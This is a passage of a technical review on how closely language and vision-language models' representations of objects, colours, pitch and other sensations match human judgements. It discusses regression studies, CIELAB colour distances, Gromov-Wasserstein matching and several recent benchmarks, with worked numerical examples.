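| Longest text the model can take in | r = 0.35 | β = 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | β = −0.045 |
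| Parameter count | r = 0.45 | not significant |
| Number of layers | r = 0.41 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | not significant |

For the two yes-or-no ingredients, t is the difference between the average scores of models with and without the ingredient, divided by the standard error. The standard error measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. A t below about 2 is usually too small to distinguish from chance. For the other ingredients, r is the correlation with the score. The β values are the regression's estimates. For instruction tuning, a β of 0.13 means the regression predicts that a tuned model will score about 0.13 higher than an otherwise identical untuned one.

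Image training made no detectable difference when analyzed alone, but it predicted a lower score in the joint regression. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that current methods of training on images may limit models' alignment with humans.

### How holding things fixed changes an effect

An ingredient can have no effect on its own but a negative one in the joint regression if the models that have it also tend to have something else that helps. Suppose that instruction tuning adds 0.15 to a model's score and image training subtracts 0.05, and that most of the image-trained models happen to be tuned (the numbers are invented):

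| | Not tuned | Tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.20 (5 models) | 0.35 (5 models) | 0.275 |
| Trained on images | 0.15 (1 model) | 0.30 (5 models) | 0.275 |

If we compare only tuned models, or only untuned ones, the image-trained models score 0.05 lower, even though the two overall averages are identical. The regression makes this kind of comparison for all the ingredients at once.

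In the real data, models with more attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) scored higher on average, but they also tended to be better in other respects. Once the regression controlled for those differences, more heads predicted a lower score.

The result for parameter count needs more care, because parameter count largely depends on other ingredients in the regression. In a standard language model, it is roughly

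parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where width is the length of the vector passed between layers. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters by this formula. Once the number of layers and the width are fixed, there is little left for parameter count to explain. Its lack of a separate effect therefore doesn't mean that larger models are no more human-like. They were more human-like on average, and the regression credits the improvement to width, which is one of the main ways of making a model larger.

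Studdiford and colleagues checked whether overlap between the ingredients could have distorted their results, and found no serious problem with any of the significant ingredients. This makes the findings on tuning and width more credible, but it doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of width.

### How firm the image result is

The estimate for image training is −0.102, with a standard error of 0.052. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to about zero, so the data are compatible with a large harm or with practically none. The regression tested about a dozen ingredients, so it would not be surprising if one reached this level of significance by chance.

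Few of the models had learned from images, which the researchers acknowledge makes their conclusions about such models less reliable. Of the 75 in the study's published ranking, only seven are generally known to accept them: Phi-3.5-vision and the 4B, 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3, each of which appears both before and after instruction tuning. The Gemma models show how much a single estimate can hide:

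| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (text-only) | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 27B (accepts images) | 0.143 | 0.460 |

Before tuning, the model that accepts images scored far lower than its text-only predecessor, but after tuning it scored slightly higher. The two generations also differ in many other ways, so neither difference measures the effect of visual training. All three untuned Gemma 3 models scored below 0.15, which may only mean that they answered the questions badly. Qwen2.5 7B, a text-only model, scored 0.104 before tuning and 0.459 after. If the researchers counted Gemma 3 as image-trained, its three low scores could account for much of the negative estimate.

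Phi-3.5-vision scored 0.400, compared with 0.457 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.412 for Phi-3-mini, two text-only models of similar size from the same family. This also suggests that images did not help, but the difference from Phi-3-mini is small.

Studdiford and colleagues repeated the regression 10,000 times on random sets of 50 models and got similar results. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a few unusual models, but resampling can't make up for the shortage of image-trained ones. They also repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". They again reported the effects of instruction tuning and attention heads, among others, but not the negative effect of images.

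The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They could not account for what was in each model's training text, since developers often don't publish it. They recommend training new models that vary only one factor at a time. Until then, their study is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from images on this test, but weak evidence that images do harm.

### Two results that trouble a simple scaling story

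Scale alone does not seem to explain how human-like a model is. Among the open-weight models, scores on the similarity test rose with general ability, correlating at 0.74 with results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The researchers added GPT-5.4 to see roughly how high a leading model would score. Its reported BIG-Bench Hard result was 90.9, but several open-weight models with much lower results were closer to people on the similarity test.

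One possible reason for GPT-5.4's score is the training that follows the first stage of instruction tuning. OLMo 7B's score fell from 0.357 to 0.241 in its last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. That drop is larger than the estimated effect of images. But Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.352 to 0.424 at the same stage, so such training doesn't always make a model less human-like. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-5.4 to tell whether later training explains its score.

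The other surprise was fastText, whose word vectors scored notably high even though it is tiny compared with any of the language models. The researchers used its vectors directly instead of asking it questions, which gave it an advantage.

The choice of objects may also have helped fastText. Word vectors are good at capturing an object's category, but this doesn't help when choosing among three foods or three animals. The test rarely requires such a choice. The 128 objects include 31 foods, 20 animals and 15 items of clothing, and all three objects belong to the same category in only about 2% of the possible triplets, leaving aside a mixed group labelled "other".

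Instruction tuning, the strongest predictor of the overall score, tended to move objects of the same category closer together. Visual training could have improved a model's knowledge of colour or texture without changing that score much.

### A benchmark of word and picture pairs

A newer comparison seems to favour text-only models more clearly. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, describe a website where people see two pairs of items and choose the pair that is more alike. For example, they might judge whether "lemon" and "anchor" are more alike than "jacket" and "river". Each item is a word or a picture of what the word names. The first release contains 2,875 judgements from 115 people.

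The researchers tested 12 embedding models, which turn an item into a vector but don't answer questions, so they counted the pair whose vectors had the higher cosine similarity as the model's choice. The seven text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons and the five multimodal models on 52.2% to 56.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

However, the two groups judged different sets of items. The text-only models judged only pairs of words, while the multimodal models' scores are averages over word pairs, picture pairs, and word-picture pairs. In principle, the text-only models could have scored higher just because their items were easier.

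The multimodal models did worst on pairs of words, where some agreed with people on less than 50% of the comparisons. They agreed on 58.5% to 63.5% of the comparisons between pairs of pictures and 51.5% to 56.1% of the mixed ones. This suggests that, on the items both groups of models judged, the text-only models have a larger advantage than the headline figures imply.

Li and colleagues suggest that putting words and pictures into a shared space may leave less capacity for fine distinctions between words. But all five multimodal models are CLIP-type models, so their text networks learned mainly from captions. Captions probably provide little information about many of the verbs and adjectives in the word list. The difference may therefore come from the training text rather than the images.

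The measurements are also imprecise. With only 100 different comparisons between pairs of words, a model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time, barely more than by chance. Most of those were probably mixed comparisons, since the word-only ones had about nine judgements each. But low agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers formed the pairs at random, and pairs like lemon and anchor or jacket and river have little in common.

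### Adding language to image models

Research on image models seems to point the other way. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) tested dozens of vision networks on the THINGS odd-one-out choices. They gave each network the three photographs and inferred its choice from how similar its vectors for them were. They compared networks trained to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with networks such as CLIP that were trained on images and captions.

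With their original vectors, the image-text models had no consistent advantage. One version of CLIP matched 46.7% of human choices, while AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, matched 50.5%. The researchers then reweighted and combined the numbers in each network's vectors to best fit people's choices, and tested the result on objects left out of the fitting. After this change, the image-text models reached about 60% to 61%, while most of the ImageNet models were between 50% and 57%. The human ceiling was 67.2%. The image-text models evidently had more of the relevant information, but the original distances between their vectors did not weight it correctly.

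The image-text models may have done well because of the size and variety of their training data rather than the captions. A very large network trained only to classify images did just as well, and it had learned from about three billion images in some 30,000 classes, far more than ImageNet provides. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) came to a similar conclusion from 86 models. The amount of training data was a main factor in how well a model matched people's choices, and the models that matched them well were commonly trained on images with text.

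More data may not be enough either. The image-text models learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet all scored similarly. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between parameter count and human alignment. Training on human choices seems to help more. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) adjusted the image vectors of SigLIP, an existing model similar to CLIP, to fit people's odd-one-out choices, which brought the model close to the human ceiling.

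Even if captions help image models, images may not help language models, because the two kinds of model lack different information. A network trained only on photographs can learn from them that a baseball and an onion are both round and pale, but a photograph of a baseball doesn't show that it goes with a glove. Captions can supply that connection. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, sports-related objects were among those on which the image-text models and the very large classifier did much better than the other models.

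A language model has already learned from text that a baseball goes with a glove. Photographs could teach it more about how a baseball looks, but odd-one-out choices depend more on category and use than on colour or texture, so what a model learns from images affects fewer choices than what it learns from text.

The models' inputs also differ. The image models receive the same photographs as people, while a language model in Studdiford and colleagues' test receives only a word, such as "onion". Visual training can therefore help the language model only if it has retained information about what onions look like.

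## Colour spaces recovered from words

Objects in an odd-one-out task usually differ in category and use as well as in colour, so a model can make most choices with little information about colour. Researchers can remove this shortcut by asking only about colours. They can then test whether a model places crimson nearer to scarlet than to turquoise, which is separate from whether it correctly identifies strawberries as red.

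Colour is also a favourite test because researchers can calculate roughly how different two colours look without collecting new ratings. CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976, gives every colour three coordinates. L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. In the original version, the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

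ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Under controlled conditions, the smallest colour difference people can notice is about 2.3 units in CIELAB. However, CIELAB only approximates human judgements, and it works best for small differences. Once two colours look completely different, moving them further apart barely changes how different they look. Abdou and colleagues allowed for this by converting each distance d into a similarity of exp(−0.001 × d²), which is 0.90 for colours 10 units apart, 0.08 at 50 units and almost zero at 100.

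### Eighteen colour words

Abdou and colleagues took their colours from the Munsell chart, a set of 330 colour chips that covers the range people can see. In an earlier survey, 51 people had given each chip a one-word name, using 122 different words in all. The researchers kept the 18 most common words and placed each one at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name.

To get the models' vectors, they put each colour word into hundreds of simple sentences about things that come in many colours, such as skirts and fans. BERT's best layer then had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB, about the same as with sentences taken from the web. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from RoBERTa, a related model, when it was given the word alone. But the average across layers was near zero with single words, so that score is probably partly due to choosing the best of many layers.

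The researchers also fitted a regression to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from word vectors. A chip has no word vector, so they averaged the vectors of the names people had given it. If 40 people called a chip "green" and 11 called it "turquoise", its vector was 40/51 of the "green" vector plus 11/51 of the "turquoise" vector. The score was the share of variation that the regression explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the chips' coordinates. BERT scored up to 0.76.

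This result looks much better than the rank correlations, but people's naming choices could account for most of it. A chip that half of people call green and half call blue probably lies somewhere between the two, and the regression can learn this from the proportions alone. Without the researchers' penalty on large weights, almost any 18 distinct vectors, even random ones, would produce the same predictions. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between the names and the colours. Vectors from simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, which also supports this explanation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which also compares language models with CIELAB, avoids such a regression because the fitting distorts distances and easily overfits with about 20 colours. The rank correlations are therefore the better evidence, and they show a real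 but weak match.

### Warm and cool colours

Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier research on how efficiently people communicate colours. That research measured the surprisal of a chip c, which is higher when its names leave a listener with more chips to choose from:

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) × log₂[1 / P(c|w)]

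The sum is over all names w, P(w|c) is the probability that a speaker uses the name w for the chip, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears w picks the chip. Suppose everyone calls 10 chips "yellow" and 60 chips "green", and uses neither word for anything else. The surprisal is log₂ 10 = 3.3 for a yellow chip and log₂ 60 = 5.9 for a green one. Warm colours tend to have lower surprisal across languages. One proposed reason is that the objects people need to talk about are more often warm-coloured, while backgrounds such as sky and grass are cool.

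Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias affects which words appear together in text, and so affects the models. Predictions were worse for chips with higher surprisal, but the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17. This correlation may also come partly from the naming data, because 60 chips that everyone calls "green" would get the same vector, so no regression could tell them apart.

Colour words matched CIELAB better if they more often directly described a noun, as in "a red skirt", but not if they more often appeared in statements such as "the banana is yellow". Explicit statements of colour therefore don't seem especially useful. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tested VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models trained on text together with images or video, and found no major differences from the text-only models.

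### Names that people invent

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) uses 953,522 pairs of colours and English names collected from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a colour. The names, such as "chewed bubblegum pink", are up to five words long. The researchers scored them for concreteness, from 1 to 5, and for subjectivity, from 0 to 1. "Red pine brown" scored 4.3 for concreteness and "mysterious skyscape" scored 1.9, while "mathematically perfect purple" scored the maximum of 1 for subjectivity.

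Loyola and colleagues repeated the regression with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and also used a form of matching that needs no labels. The match between names and colours was poor overall and got worse as the names became more subjective. The researchers conclude that models may need grounding to handle such descriptions.

This conclusion requires a comparison with people. A sighted person who hears "mysterious skyscape" may not pick a colour close to the one a user of the website had in mind. If people can't recover the colour from the name, we shouldn't expect a model with visual training to do so. The drop for subjective names could therefore be partly due to the names themselves, not just to what text-only models lack.

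The models did better at comparing colours. Given several examples, they had to fill in the missing word in sentences like "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", where the right answer was "darker". The correct word was often their top choice out of 81 possibilities, and subjectivity made little difference. This may mean that the models have information about relative lightness that the regression misses, but some answers can be guessed from the names with little knowledge of colour, such as that "light forest greenish" is lighter than "dead field green".

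In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the same researchers, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, tested newer text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each layer's colour representations with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment, a measure related to RSA on which 1 is a perfect match. For ordinary descriptions in English, the score peaked at about 0.2 in the first few layers and had fallen by around 80% by the last. English names that included a basic colour term, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while names without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at no more than 0.10.

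Shared words may explain part of that difference. The researchers averaged the vectors for all the words in a name, so "dark green" and "light green" would get similar vectors even if the vector for "green" contained no information about how green looks. In several models, the peak came before the first layer had processed the words.

A model can score low and still contain information about colour. A simple classifier trained on activations from the sixth layer of Mistral 7B, a text-only model, told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, but this distinction had little influence on the overall distances. The study also included one vision-language model, PaliGemma 2, but did not settle whether visual training preserves more of the colour structure in later layers.

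### Matching colours without labels

RSA uses labels: it compares the distances from red in one space with the distances from red in the other. A high correlation may only mean that both spaces put reds with reds and blues with blues, while the arrangement within each group differs. Gromov-Wasserstein matching is a stricter test because it has to work out which colour is which from the distances alone. It works as follows:

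1. Calculate the distances between all the colours in each space, and scale them to run from 0 to 1.
2. Pair each colour in one space with a point in the other, ignoring the labels.
3. For every two colours, compare the distance between them with the distance between their partners, square the difference, and add up the results.
4. Look for the pairing with the smallest total.
5. Reveal the labels and count how many colours have been paired with themselves. This percentage is the matching rate.

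In symbols, the method looks for the pairing Γ that gives

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one space, D′ₖₗ is the distance between points k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that pairs i with k. The sum runs over all i, j, k and l.

Suppose people's distances are 0.2 for red and orange, 0.9 for orange and blue, and 1.0 for red and blue. A model has three unlabelled points, with distances of 1.0 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. There are six possible pairings:

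| Red | Orange | Blue | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | A | 0.02 |
| C | B | A | 0.06 |
| A | C | B | 0.72 |
| C | A | B | 0.86 |
| A | B | C | 1.04 |
| B | A | C | 1.14 |

The first pairing fits best. For instance, it matches people's 0.2 between red and orange with the model's 0.3 between B and C. The formula counts each pair of colours twice and multiplies the total by a constant, but this doesn't change which pairing fits best. If the correct labels are red for B, orange for C and blue for A, the matching rate is 100%.

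The second-best pairing, which swaps red and orange, fits almost as well. If we exchange the model's distances of 1.0 and 0.8, so that its orange is slightly further from blue than its red is, the swapped pairing becomes the best fit and the matching rate drops to 33%. A small error in the distances can therefore change the matching rate a lot.

With 93 colours, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible one-to-one pairings, far too many to check. Instead, an algorithm starts from a random Γ that can divide a colour's weight among several partners, and improves it step by step. It may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run it many times and keep the result with the lowest total.

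### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, published in *Scientific Reports* in July 2024. Their data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness, who rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. The pairs were drawn from 93 colours, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

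GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs. Following Marjieh and colleagues, the researchers gave the models hex codes instead of colour names. These six-character codes specify colours on web pages by the amounts of red, green and blue light, so pure red is FF0000. For comparison, the researchers calculated the distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, which uses the amounts of red, green and blue directly.

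| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The matching rate expected by chance is 1.1%. The low matching rate for RGB suggests that GPT-4 was not just comparing the numbers in the codes. GPT-3.5 usually failed to find the exact colour, but it tended to pair colours with similar ones, so it had the rough layout of the human colour space.

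Kawakita and colleagues argue that matching rates reveal fine structure that correlations miss. CIELAB's correlation with people is only slightly lower than GPT-4's, yet hardly any of its colours are matched correctly. But the matching rate may exaggerate such differences. Colours lie roughly on a circle, so a rotated or mirrored arrangement can fit the distances nearly as well as the correct one. If a mirrored arrangement fits even slightly better, nearly every colour is mismatched. The correlations of 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 suggest a much smaller improvement than the matching rates of 11.8% and 91.4%, which don't show that GPT-4's colour space is eight times as human-like.

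The correlation of 0.71 also affects how to interpret the earlier studies, which used CIELAB as their standard. A model that matched CIELAB perfectly would agree with these ratings less well than GPT-4 does. Some of the mismatch in those studies may therefore come from CIELAB rather than the models.

### Colours that go with concepts

Besides judging how similar colours are, people associate them with concepts, from strawberries to justice. Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how well each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts. They again gave the model hex codes, whereas the people in the study had seen coloured patches.

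The average correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.67, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human data. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. Asking GPT-4 for each rating ten times and averaging the answers raised the average correlation only to 0.69.

GPT-4 did best on concepts that people associate strongly with a few colours. Concrete concepts also tended to score higher, but concreteness made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for how concentrated the associations were. So the model did not seem to have trouble with abstract concepts just because nobody can see them.

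The researchers also compared GPT-4 with methods that estimate the same associations from photographs. For five fruits, GPT-4 did about as well as a method that counts the colours in images. For a wider set of fruits and vegetables, its average correlation was 0.80, against 0.71 for a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether people could work out what the colours in a chart stood for. Colours chosen from GPT-4's ratings worked well, and in some cases better than colours chosen from people's ratings.

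### Two explanations for GPT-4's lead

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 could come from the images in its training data, which show which colours look alike and what colour things are. As with the word ratings, it could equally come from GPT-4 having learned more from text.

Hex codes make the textual explanation more plausible. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that web page code contains exact colour values alongside ordinary writing about what the page shows. A text-only model could learn from this which codes go with "crimson" or "sunset". GPT-3.5 might also have had a reasonable colour space but read the codes poorly, in which case its low matching rate would understate what it knew about colours.

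Kawakita and colleagues also showed coloured patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes. GPT-4 evidently didn't need to see the colours during the test, but the researchers leave open whether it had learned about them from text alone or also from images during training.

Training on images doesn't guarantee a human-like colour space either. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 image encoders with a model of how people name colours, in which a colour can belong partly to several categories. Two encoders trained without text, by filling in hidden parts of images, had correlations of about 0.67 with the human categories. Those trained on images with captions, including CLIP, had correlations between 0.44 and 0.56. But the paper also cites a study of 16 networks in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements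 of colour similarity, so the ranking depends on the measure.

In photographs, the caption-trained encoders were the best at representing the colour of the main object and did worse on the background. That could help a model learn that strawberries are red, even if it adds little to knowledge of how colours relate to one another. To test whether images improve either kind of knowledge, researchers would need to give the same colour questions to two matched language models, one trained with images and one without, using colour names as well as hex codes.

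## Sensory judgements with and without images

Colour tests alone can't show whether GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 because of images or because of more text. Photographs contain no sounds or tastes, so if images were responsible, GPT-4 should have improved more on colour than on the other senses. Marjieh and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for similarity judgements about colour and five other kinds of sensation.

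### Six kinds of sensation

The models received a short description of the task, three example pairs with people's ratings, and a new pair to rate from 0 to 1. The researchers collected ten ratings of each pair from each model and correlated the averages with the human data. The last column below gives GPT-4's correlation minus the average of the other two models' correlations.

| Sensation | What people judged | Best correlation with people | GPT-4's gain |
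|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.16 |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | none |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | 0.84 (GPT-4) | 0.15 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.14 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | 0.16 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | none |

Four of the human datasets came from older publications, which the models' training data may have covered. The researchers collected the other data themselves, from 55 people for pitch and 64 for consonants.

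Nobody had rated similarity for loudness or taste. The older experiments had instead recorded how often people mistook one stimulus for another, and Marjieh and colleagues converted these confusions into similarities:

similarity of x and y = √[(pₓᵧ × pᵧₓ) / (pₓₓ × pᵧᵧ)]

Here pₓᵧ is the probability of mistaking x for y, and pₓₓ is the probability of identifying x correctly. If people confuse two tastes 20% of the time in each direction and identify each correctly 60% of the time, the similarity is √(0.04 / 0.36) = 0.33.

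The models also reproduced some well-known patterns. GPT-4's colour ratings formed a colour wheel, and its consonant ratings grouped sounds by where in the mouth people produce them. GPT-3's pitch ratings formed a spiral in which each turn is an octave, or a doubling of frequency. Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, and GPT-3's ratings reflected this similarity without training on images or sound.

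Marjieh and colleagues consider GPT-4 to be on a par with people for pitch and consonants, where the reliability of the human ratings was 0.95 and 0.63. Their 2023 preprint gave lower figures of 0.90 and 0.46. The published figures include the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full data from the correlation r between two halves:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

For consonants, this is 2 × 0.46 / 1.46 = 0.63, so the correction accounts for the difference.

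"On a par" somewhat overstates how closely GPT-4 matched people's judgements of consonants. With a reliability of 0.63, a model that perfectly matched people's average judgement would have an expected correlation of about √0.63 = 0.79, and GPT-4 reached 0.57. For pitch, it reached 0.92 out of a possible 0.97.

### No special gain for colour

GPT-4 improved by about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as on colour. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that richer training on text, rather than images, produced the improvement. Converting the correlations to the arctanh scale that Xu, Peng and colleagues used for word ratings still doesn't support the visual explanation, because the gain is then larger for pitch (0.59) than for colour (0.37), though smaller for consonants (0.19).

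The evidence from taste is weaker than it looks. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation for taste, and GPT-4 beat the average of the two older models only because GPT-3's low score pulled that average down. Without taste, the argument depends on the results for pitch and consonants, and on the lack of gain for loudness and timbre.

The comparison shows that something other than images can produce a gain as large as the one for colour. Images may still have contributed to GPT-4's colour judgements, because better text training may not help every sense equally. For example, it might have added 0.16 for pitch but only 0.05 for colour, with images adding the rest.

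Xu, Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the largest gains on vision-related scales. But rating how strongly people experience words through sight is a different task from judging how alike 14 colours are. GPT-3.5 may have had more room to improve on the first task than the second, since physics textbooks list the colours of the spectrum in order.

### The same colours in four forms

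In a further experiment, GPT-4 judged the 14 colours from four kinds of input. Its correlation with people was:

- 0.84 with hex codes
- 0.79 with colour names, such as "amber" and "lawn green"
- 0.77 with pictures of the two colours side by side
- 0.53 with lists of words that 17 people had associated with each colour.

As in the test with 93 colours, GPT-4 did not need pictures of the colours, but the results don't show that pictures are a worse input than codes. The picture version included no example ratings, and GPT-4 rated each pair only once because OpenAI limited the number of requests. The version with colour names was also at a disadvantage, because the two longest wavelengths were both called "red".

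Marjieh and colleagues infer that textual information is enough for accurate judgements. GPT-4 needed only text in the question, but changing the input can't show whether it had learned about amber and lawn green from text or from photographs.

### Measurements in place of sensations

The three sensations with the highest correlations, pitch, loudness and colour, are also the ones that a number can describe. People in the pitch experiment heard two tones and had to judge them by ear. A model that receives "300 Hz" and "600 Hz" has the result of a physical measurement, and can calculate the distance in semitones:

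distance = 12 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

This formula gives 12 semitones, exactly an octave, for 300 and 600 Hz, and 7.0 for 300 and 450 Hz. A model that had learned the formula from text and read that notes an octave apart sound alike could predict people's ratings well without any information about how tones sound. For loudness, subtracting one decibel value from the other may be enough.

GPT-4's explanations are consistent with this, although such explanations are unreliable. They mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other.

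The researchers were concerned that the models might be recalling tables of musical notes, which list each piano key's frequency, so they shifted every frequency randomly by a tenth of a semitone. The correlations stayed high, at 0.86 for GPT-3, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-4, so the models didn't need the exact values in the tables. But this shift changes a frequency by only about 0.6%, for example from 440 Hz to 442.5 Hz, and neighbouring notes are about 6% apart, so a model could still find the nearest note in a remembered table. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the models calculated their answers from the frequencies, which would work for any frequency.

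A hex code is also a measurement, so a model can compare two colours by comparing their amounts of red, green and blue. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of 93 colours agreed with people's better than distances between these amounts did, so GPT-4 must have done more than compare the amounts. It did nearly as well with colour names, which contain no numbers. The problem is therefore less serious for colour than for pitch, where every version of the test included the measurement.

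Colour naming depends more on the codes. Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose among 15 names for each of the 330 Munsell chips, and compared their choices with those of 103 British people who saw the colours on a screen. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means two groups sorted the chips identically and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance, GPT-3 scored 0.39, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59. Two groups of people compared with each other scored about 0.74. GPT-4 used "turquoise" as the main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

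When the researchers replaced the hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, GPT-4's colour naming got worse, but its similarity judgements did not. They suggest that GPT-4 learned its colour names largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. Models can learn subtle naming habits from such text. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made this distinction when asked in Russian.

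### When a model has to listen

Models that accept audio can take a fairer test of hearing. In *PitchBench*, Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues (2026) played notes to five such models. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 14.9% of single notes and Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus identified 91.6%, while a conventional signal-processing program identified 95.8%.

Few people can name a note without hearing a reference note, so Gemini's low score could still be human-like. But most people can tell which of two notes is higher. On that task, Gemini scored 71.2% and Qwen 72.7%, while the program scored 98.5%. A large language model can learn from text exactly how pitches relate and still judge real notes poorly.

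Qwen's results also show the reverse. It scored 86.5% when asked to list the notes in a sequence, but gave the correct interval between two notes only 15.7% of the time. It could usually measure the pitches but didn't use them to work out the interval.

Speech sounds show a similar gap. *Hearing Like Humans* (2026) tested whether speech models judge sounds as rounded or pointed, as people do when they match "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. The similarities among people's judgements correlated at 0.43 with spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies. For Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, Step-Audio2 and GPT-Audio-1.5, the correlation was no higher than 0.054. GPT-4's orderly grouping of consonants is therefore a poor predictor of how a model would respond to recordings of them.

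### Naming colours from pixels

Vision-language models can also take a patch of colour as input instead of a colour code. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name colours in one word. The models matched human names 83% to 100% of the time on 111 typical, strongly coloured chips. On all 330 Munsell chips, their accuracy was 64% to 83%.

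Some of that drop is expected, because people also disagree more about the colours between typical reds and typical oranges. For the full set, the researchers compared the models with two mathematical models of human colour naming rather than with people, so it isn't clear how well a person would have scored.

The researchers then let the models answer freely, 100 times for each of 957 colours. All the models shared 21 terms, which made up about two thirds of their answers. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 separated "light blue" from "dark blue". Models with larger vocabularies mostly added words such as "light" and "dark" instead of using names like "crimson".

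Both the language model and the vision encoder affected these choices. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four sizes of InternVL, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, with the same encoder and training method, and found that the colour vocabulary changed with the size of the language model. A model's colour names are therefore an imperfect measure of how it represents colours. GLM, for example, might represent two blues differently and still call both "blue".

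Starting with a word and choosing a colour avoids that problem. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used a board game in which players match words to colours on a grid of 480. They compared 316 people with 162 CLIP-type models. For each model, they took the colours whose image vectors were closest to the word's vector as its choices.

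The models did well on foods, plants and other concrete things, and even reproduced the idealised colours people remember instead of the exact ones. They did much worse on abstract words and popular culture, often defaulting to blue. Carefully selected training data reduced the worst errors more than very large, unfiltered collections did. Photographs can teach a model the colour of a carrot, but they help less with associations that come from elsewhere, such as the popular song that led most of the Spanish speakers to choose yellow for "tractor".

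### Coarse and fine differences

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on tasks that included the reverse of the hex-code problem, in which a model sees a plain image of one colour and chooses its code from several options. Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose correctly 49% of the time, although it answered 76% of colour-recognition questions correctly. The researchers didn't give people this task because people aren't used to distinguishing colour codes, so failing it is weak evidence that a model's colour concepts are unlike human ones. People outperformed every model on all the tasks they did take.

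*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) uses generated images for which standard formulas determine the right answer, and does not ask models for codes. Yue, Xiao and colleagues tested five open-weight models and three commercial ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

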